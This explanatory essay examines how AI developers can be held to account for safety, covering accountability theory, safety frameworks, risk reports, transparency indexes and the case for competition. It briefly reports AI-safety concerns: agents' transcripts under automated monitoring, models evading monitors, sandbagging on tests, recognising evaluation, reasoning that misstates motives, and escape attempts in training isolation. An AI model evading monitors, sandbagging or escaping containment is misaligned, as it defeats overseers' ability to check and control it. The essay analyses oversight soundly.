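# Holding AI companies to account: demands that they explain safety and justify building frontier AI in a competitive market

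## What does it mean to hold an AI company to account for safety?

Holding an AI company to account for safety means making it explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge its answers and impose or trigger consequences. The few private companies that build the most capable AI systems also hold most of the evidence about the dangers. Legislators, campaigners, researchers and former employees have all tried to hold these companies to account. They want to know why a company thinks its systems are safe, and many also want to know why firms that compete for customers and capital should be building such systems at all.

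### The companies and their systems

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. A developer is a company that trains frontier AI systems. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and SpaceXAI, the AI business Elon Musk created by merging his company xAI into SpaceX.

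Journalists and politicians often call these companies "Big Tech". The label used to mean Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, while OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups that relied on those companies' money. The difference in size has largely gone. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI is still unlisted and is valued at about $1.25 trillion in International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, which also puts Google's stake in its rival Anthropic at about 13.7%.

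As money has flowed into AI, the term "Big Tech" has expanded to include AI companies, though not consistently. The headline of Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) uses it for newer AI firms as well as Google, while Ashley Gold of Semafor, in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), still separates "Big Tech" from "AI labs". The broad usage hides the fact that Meta mostly uses AI to strengthen its advertising and social media businesses, whereas Anthropic has no other business to fall back on.

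A developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, restrict the term to systems that only the developer's own organisation can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately include models that a company sells to customers and also uses to run its own research. The wider definition seems more useful, since much of the risk comes from what a model has access to. Kwon and Casper themselves describe internal versions that comply with any request, and internal permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to start training runs. The scale is already large. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision)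 doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Researchers differ on how severe the situation must be. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term only for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others think they could end in human extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to any system whose behaviour developers can no longer reliably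 predict or steer. Pistillo and colleagues, at the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguish degrees of loss of control and classify a series of incidents in 2026 as "bounded", meaning serious but possible to contain. A company could therefore truthfully deny any loss of control in Bengio's sense in a year when it had several cases by Apollo's count, so anyone who asks about it has to specify which definition they mean.

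### Bovens's definition

"Accountability" is a loose word in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about European Union institutions and wanted a definition narrow enough to test. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

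Suppose a company's tests show that its new model is good at breaking into computer networks. The company adds safeguards, decides they are sufficient, and releases the model. It also publishes a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. A committee of legislators then examines the decision. To meet every part of Bovens's definition, the company must explain to the committee why it thought the safeguards were sufficient and answer follow-up questions, and the committee must reach a view. The company may then face consequences, such as a regulator's order or a new law.

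Removing any one of these parts leaves something short of accountability. Without the committee or an equivalent, the company publishes its system card but nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. Bovens calls this transparency, which he regards as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it. If the committee exists but the company owes it nothing, executives can choose whether to appear, when, and what to discuss. If the company owes facts but no justification, the committee receives test scores and has to guess why anyone thought them good enough. If the committee cannot ask questions, the company can write at length about network intrusion and leave out what the model did during internal use. If the committee asks questions but never reaches a judgement, it produces only a record of what was said. And if its judgement cannot lead to anything, the process is what Bovens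 calls "non-committal provision of information".

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, but the forum need not use its sanction. Bad publicity can count as a sanction, and another body may impose it, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then acts. A televised hearing could pass this test. Bovens separates the question of whether an arrangement counts as accountability from whether it is any good, so passing the test would not settle whether embarrassment is an adequate consequence for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

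The definition fits AI companies imperfectly because Bovens had public bodies in mind. A ministry gets its authority from voters through a chain of delegation and answers to them through the same chain. A private developer has no such chain, and its accountability to the public is closest to what Bovens calls social accountability, where giving an account is basically voluntary and the audience often has no power to judge or punish.

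*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's scheme to 43 real disputes, including one in which British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels. The institutions under challenge denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of complaint, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made a concession and delayed. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their catalogue cannot show how common each tactic is. They found that outcomes depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and could be traced to a source.

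Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors answer for what they have done. This is a problem for people worried about frontier AI, since much of what they fear has not happened. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes the related point that a person harmed by blameworthy action almost always has standing to demand an explanation. Someone who fears a future harm has a weaker claim to be heard. Bovens does accept that actors behave differently when they expect to be judged, and that a parliament may make ministers defend a position before they negotiate it. Critics of AI developers need this forward-looking kind of accountability, because an inquiry held after a severe loss of control would come too late to be of much use.

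### What the developer sees and outsiders do not

A forum also has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. This is difficult because the developer knows much that the forum needs to know, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Outsiders see the product and whatever the company publishes. They can hardly repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

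When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, reporters write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must give the regulator trial protocols and results before and during testing.

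Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know about internal systems, such as how long agents run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Outsiders mostly have to piece the answers together. Anthropic, for instance, does not report how many transcripts (records of agents' activity) its internal agents generate. It has reported that automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand on its most-used internal platform, that this comes to roughly 100,000 flags a week, and that people review about 50 of those. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimated a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which means that humans read about one in a million, or fewer. That share is very small, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether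 automated filtering catches nearly everything that a human should see. Finding out would require planting known flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of that kind for the human reviewers.

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this information private. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive position and security. Charnock and colleagues add that a detailed account of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model (one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions), get around them. They also argue that if one company were known to be moving computing power into internal research, its rivals might do the same. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. This deals with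 most of the objections, but the public must then rely on the judgement of the few people who have read the details.

The developer's advantage has limits, though. Bengio and colleagues stress that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced an output, that tests before release do not reliably find dangerous capabilities, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An honest company may therefore have no good answer, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company doesn't know the answer or is hiding it.

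### Disclosure, explanation and justification

Bovens treats "explain and justify" as a single obligation, but with AI companies it helps to distinguish between supplying facts, explaining and justifying.

Disclosure means supplying facts. For the model that can break into networks, those would include its test scores and how often the safeguards failed. Explanation means giving the reasoning that led from those facts to a decision. The company would say why it considered that failure rate acceptable, given who would be using the model and for what. The most demanding form of explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Justification means giving reasons for the activity itself, including why a company should build a machine with this skill, sell it, and do so at a speed that depends partly on its rivals. Anyone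 who asks for those reasons is also questioning the market-based approach, in which governments leave the building, release and pace of frontier AI mainly to competing private companies.

A company can disclose a lot about a model without showing that it is safe or justifying the decision to build it. A long system card may contain hundreds of results but no argument that they show the model is safe, and even an excellent safety case for one model doesn't explain why competing firms should be building the next. The three demands also need to be judged by different people. An engineer with enough access can check a test score, and a panel of specialists can look for flaws in a safety case. No experiment can settle whether the benefits of frontier AI warrant imposing its risks on people who never agreed to them, so that question belongs more naturally with legislatures and voters. Much of the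 frustration in public exchanges with AI companies comes from their answering a different question from the one they were asked, such as describing their testing programme when asked why they are in the race.

### Self-regulation and how information gets out

AI companies have mostly regulated themselves, writing their own safety rules and judging whether they have met them. The central document is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. They also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

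In *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, argued against this arrangement: "Big Tech gets to decide. Nobody else has a veto." The group compared AI with Wall Street before 2008, with the drug companies behind the opioid epidemic and with oil companies that rejected climate research. But banks and drug makers already had regulators, and the group itself blamed the opioid epidemic on the industry's influence over drug approval. These examples are warnings about weak or captured oversight at least as much as about self-regulation.

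Many of the companies' safety promises are voluntary commitments, which are made publicly and carry no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. They can still help hold a company to account. Bovens accepts that an actor may impose an obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit. A published promise also gives outsiders a standard to cite when they challenge the company, though the company can usually rewrite that standard.

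Information leaves a company when the company volunteers it, someone else reveals it, or an authority compels its disclosure. Anthropic volunteered its monitoring figures. Pistillo and colleagues describe such disclosures about internal agents as sporadic, with each company choosing its own metrics, which makes the companies hard to compare.

Revelation by someone else can come from employees who speak out, journalists, or outside evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety claims. Evaluators with access can learn things the company did not know. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators often need an invitation, and the company controls their access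 and often what they may publish. In the assessment that Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive so far, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence.

A law that requires regular reports can compel disclosure, and so can a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or produce documents. Compulsion is the only route that does not depend on someone being willing to talk. But an authority has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, so to begin oversight they need information that only oversight could compel.

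## What are the companies asked about safety, and how far do their publications answer?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023) is a short leaflet with seven questions that, in the institute's view, AI companies must answer. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it campaigns on AI. Slightly condensed, it asked the companies:

1. Could your systems destroy civilization or permanently disempower humanity?
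2. Do you understand how your systems work?
3. What would make you pause, how would you do it, and how can we be sure you won't move the threshold as you approach it?
4. Could people use your systems to kill and hurt others, and how will you prevent that?
5. Are you responsible, and liable, for the harms your products cause?
6. Could humanity lose control of advanced AI, and what is your plan for preventing it?
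7. Is technology this powerful compatible with democracy?

### What would count as an answer

Whether AI could destroy civilization, escape human control or help someone to kill are questions of fact. The word "could" makes them easy to answer, and the companies had already done so. The leaflet reprints a May 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and Anthropic agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But "yes, it could" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two. It is more useful to ask how the harm would happen, how likely it is and how soon it would come. Capability tests, trials comparing what people manage with and without a model, records of real incidents, and forecasts specific enough to turn out wrong can help answer those questions.

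The leaflet quotes one such forecast, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the US Senate in July 2023. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack, unless companies put safeguards in place. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists protections the company already maintains against models helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Anthropic evidently took the forecast seriously enough to act on it, though that doesn't prove the forecast right.

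The question of whether a company understands its models needs a different test, because a company can describe its research into how models work at length without showing that it understands any particular one. Better evidence is whether its engineers can predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, or find a flaw that colleagues have deliberately planted in it. In 2026, companies still understand their models only partly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in August that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company might reasonably reply that good containment can make a system safe even if nobody fully understands it, but that claim also needs evidence.

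To answer questions about pausing, preventing misuse and keeping control, a company has to give a conditional plan, stating what it will do if something happens. Outsiders can judge the plan before anyone uses it, by checking whether it specifies a trigger and an action, and can later compare it with what the company did.

Liability is mainly a matter for courts, statutes, contracts and insurers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine developers, describes a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a suicide. A company could disclose which harms it accepts legal responsibility for, what its terms of service exclude and how much insurance it carries, but safety publications are the wrong place to look for this information. Anthropic's policy,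 for example, lists in detail what its risk reports must contain, and the list does not include who would pay for a catastrophe.

The last question, about democracy, concerns legitimacy. Votes and laws would be the best evidence of public consent. The leaflet instead cites polls, which are relevant but a poor substitute for votes. In one poll, 82% of Americans did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people).

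### Testing the answer to "What would make you pause?"

If a company says it would pause "if the risk became too great", nobody can show that it broke its word. To get an answer that can be checked, people have to ask what level of risk would trigger a pause, how the company would measure it, who would decide, what work would stop and how the public would find out.

Many researchers worry, for example, about AI that speeds up AI research, because each model could help to build the next one faster, leaving people less and less time to check the results. A company can be asked how much faster progress would have to be before it stopped, how it would measure that, and who could order the stop. It can also be asked whether the stop would apply to training and internal use or only to release, and how many days would pass before the public heard about it.

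Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, answers some of these questions well. Its threshold for automated research is fairly specific. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. At double the speed, two years of gains would arrive in one, and because gains multiply, the total would be 9 × 9, or about 81-fold.

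The measurement is much less definite. Anthropic compares progress in "aggregate capabilities" with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, but the policy specifies no particular test. The company must also judge whether the trend would lead to further acceleration. It may count speed-ups it expects as well as those it has observed. This is sensible if the aim is to act early, but it makes the finding harder to check. Anthropic has changed the definition twice since its February rewrite, in April and in July. The July version makes clear that AI does not count if it merely keeps an otherwise slowing trend going. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so two competent people with the same data could reach different conclusions about whether the company had crossed it.

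The policy clearly assigns the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose similar risks, both bodies must explicitly approve it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

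The published answers are weakest on what would make a company stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it would wait until its own precautions were at least as good. Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless. For cases like that, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Critics worry most about this case, and it may also be the most likely, since several companies are near the frontier and their safety practices are very uneven. Anthropic's reason for not committing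 to a pause is that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, but the deadline is specific enough for outsiders to hold it to.

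OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is blunter about stopping. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, though OpenAI itself writes that standard. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

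OpenAI had to apply this commitment in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It also told reporters about a two-week pause, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

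The public learned of the possible danger within a day, sooner than OpenAI had promised. Its framework commits it to releasing information about test results for "major deployments", and Astra had not been deployed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had recommended a commitment to notify the authorities whenever a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework doesn't say whether the "further development" that had to stop means training that model, training any model as capable, or using the model for research, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether a two-week partial pause was enough.

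Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, asked in effect the same question that month, argued that its existing safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The Next Web adds that the company pointed to its 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as the safeguards held. Someone with enough access could at least try to refute that answer.

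The leaflet also asked what would prevent a company from moving its threshold, and very little does. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The Safety Index reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). At Anthropic, the board can approve a change after consulting the Trust, and the company need not publish it until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object first.

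### What is in the documents

**Safety frameworks.** For each danger, a framework usually states which capability would trigger extra precautions, what those precautions are and who approves them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

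Some thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its indicators for Critical self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is a far greater acceleration than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Most of the other thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives "meaningful" help to a novice making a known biological threat, and experts could disagree about how much help that is.

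But a numerical threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to some action, and a vague threshold that triggers a serious review seems better than a precise one with no consequences. METR noted that xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most developers. A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to deployment decisions.

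According to the same index, Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Meta has added provisions on loss of control and more detail on how it identifies risks, though the reviewers still wanted a way to audit whether it follows its framework. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

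The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more basic criticism that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and plans to set a target for how well each one must work. Without a published target, readers can't tell whether "sufficiently" means stopping nine attacks in ten or all but one in a million.

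Companies now also write separate frameworks for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses catastrophic and systemic risks as defined in Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal models only in some cases, so readers interested in internal deployment need to check which of OpenAI's two frameworks a promise comes from.

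**System cards.** A system card reports on a particular model, whereas a framework describes what a company intends to do with any model. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

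The numbers in such disclosures tend to measure what a model can do. The Safety Index cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, with some runs costing under $50. That result is fairly easy to interpret, but it is much harder to find a comparable figure for how likely the model is to cause a serious attack once safeguards are in place. OpenAI treats the capability results from any one round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do.

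Anthropic introduced **risk reports** in 2026 to give an overall assessment of risk. It publishes one every three to six months, each covering several models. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also disclose noteworthy changes or lapses in the safeguards since the previous report. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must discuss its competitors and explain what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

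The reports must also explain whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. This explanation comes closer than anything else in these publications to answering the question of legitimacy. A company that profits from the activity is still judging the risks to people who had no say in it. But unlike a list of test scores, a written argument gives critics something to dispute.

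Some of the material stays private. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is over 100 pages long, and one entry on its contents page reads only "Appendix redacted". Since July the company has had to disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly, although it warns that the justification will often be very general. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer, a role that METR has since taken on.

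Alongside these reports, Anthropic keeps a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which is easier than making the projects succeed. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for each project.

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. For the risk that a misaligned model causes harm, OpenAI's framework suggests several claims the company could make: the model can't carry out the harm by itself, it reliably follows human values or instructions, monitors would catch it, or it has no access to anything it could use to cause damage. These claims need very different evidence, and an argument that relied on only one of them would be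 fragile.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also described some of the evidence it collects. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

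Suppose OpenAI claimed on this basis that a new model could not reach the internet during training. Failed escape attempts would support the claim only if the attacking models were about as capable as the new one and did not deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's own framework lists such underperformance, or "sandbagging", among the capabilities it studies. The escape attempts also would not show whether a person might accidentally give the model access. A good safety case would state these assumptions so that a critic could challenge each one.

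Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. It used to define future safety levels by lists of required controls, and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe is unlikely. The new approach can adapt to dangers that nobody foresaw. But developers may differ greatly over what makes an argument strong, as Anthropic acknowledges, and for now each company mostly judges its own arguments.

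### What the two indexes measure

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself, and its use after release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the main findings of the latest edition, published in December 2025. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which companies build other products.) The thirteen companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions.

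The average score was 17 points lower than in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a fall in transparency, and it may well be one. But some of the fall could have come from the researchers making several indicators stricter and adding companies they had never scored before, including xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. The paper suggests that large companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones. If so, a published ranking can end the worst secrecy without producing much openness.

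IBM's result also shows why transparency and safety are different. The researchers scored it on Granite 3.3, which was not among the most capable models, so IBM had fewer dangerous capabilities to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed for the other companies. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

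The AI Safety Index assesses companies' safety practices as well as their disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They graded each company from A+ to F against absolute standards rather than against the other companies, and no company did well.

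| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
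| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" here means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. The leading companies, at least, have become reasonably good at describing what they do, but the reviewers don't think any company has an adequate plan for the danger that the leaflet put first.

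The grades may not reflect companies' actual practices, because the institute relies mainly on public documents and company surveys, and only five of the nine companies returned the survey. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that keeps good practices secret could therefore get a worse grade than one that describes mediocre practices well, and a company that lies about its practices could get a better grade than either.

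The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. The institute reports overall scores to two decimal places, but the gap between Z.ai at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.87 is too small to mean anything. The institute is also not neutral. Axios reports that its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", and one indicator credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could fairly object to that indicator, since endorsing the call is more a policy position than a safety practice. But the reviewers were independent experts, and none of this makes the low grades wrong.

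Both indexes also go out of date quickly. The Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's announcement of safety cases.

### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Some of the companies' reasons for not publishing more are better than others. Anthropic lists intellectual property, public safety, legal obligations and personal privacy as grounds for redaction.

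The trade-secret argument is strong for details of how a company trains its models, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for the facts that matter most to safety, such as how often a safeguard fails. Knowing that failure rate would not help a rival much in building a better model, although it might help the rival win customers. Companies can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. In late 2026 OpenAI published its record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the data's competitive value. It did so to support its own proposals for shared measures of AI progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

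Security and misuse are better reasons for withholding information. A full description of how testers got past a safeguard would show others how to do it, and instructions that a model produced for making a pathogen should stay private. But these reasons don't usually justify withholding the fact that testers succeeded, or how many attempts they needed.

Companies also point out that the science of estimating these risks is weak. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large a safety margin a model needs. A company pressed for the probability of a catastrophe may give a figure that looks precise and means almost nothing. That is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but it doesn't justify secrecy. A company could publish a range, explain the assumptions behind it, and report how far its own experts disagree,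 since wide disagreement among the people who know the system best would itself be informative.

When information really is dangerous to publish or commercially valuable, a company can disclose it in confidence, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. If the company gave the details to a public body, officials could check whether its published summary was fair.

Anthropic's own rules make it hard to argue that it could not share unredacted material with a few security-cleared officials. At least 200 employees must receive each final Risk Report without redactions. In a full outside review, the reviewers together see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They publish their views on the company's reasoning and on whether the redactions hide anything important to their disagreements with it.

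Under this arrangement, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval, and in most cases also decides whether the conditions for a mandatory review apply. A public regulator with suitable powers would add to this, because it could choose for itself what to read, compare several companies, and act on what it found.

Confidential disclosure to governments still has problems. Officials can leak, and a government office holding the secrets of every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for hackers. The office would also need staff who could understand the material, and the companies can pay such people far more. The Safety Index describes leading developers actively seeking defence work, and a government that wants to use a model may not be the most sceptical judge of whether it is safe. If the science behind an estimate is weak, disclosing the estimate confidentially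 won't make it reliable.

These seem to me like reasons to design the body carefully, with its own experts and some independence from military customers, more than reasons to leave the evidence with the companies. Anthropic appears to accept much of this. It says in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

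## Why should competing companies build frontier AI, and do the reasons hold up?

Executives and officials mostly make the case for competing companies in essays, interviews and share prospectuses, not in safety publications. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia defend competition itself, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic mostly defends taking part in it. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis answered "I think so" and that Amodei agreed. Someone with that view can still run a frontier company, but their argument is then that a careful firm should be in the race, which is a weaker claim than that there should be a race.

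### The case for competition

The standard argument for the market-based approach is that it has delivered better models quickly and cheaply. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. In August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to new models arriving almost weekly and said the cost of building a competitive one seemed to be falling. Buyers have benefited too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Better algorithms and chips would also have cut costs under a monopoly, but a monopolist would have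 had less reason to pass the savings on.

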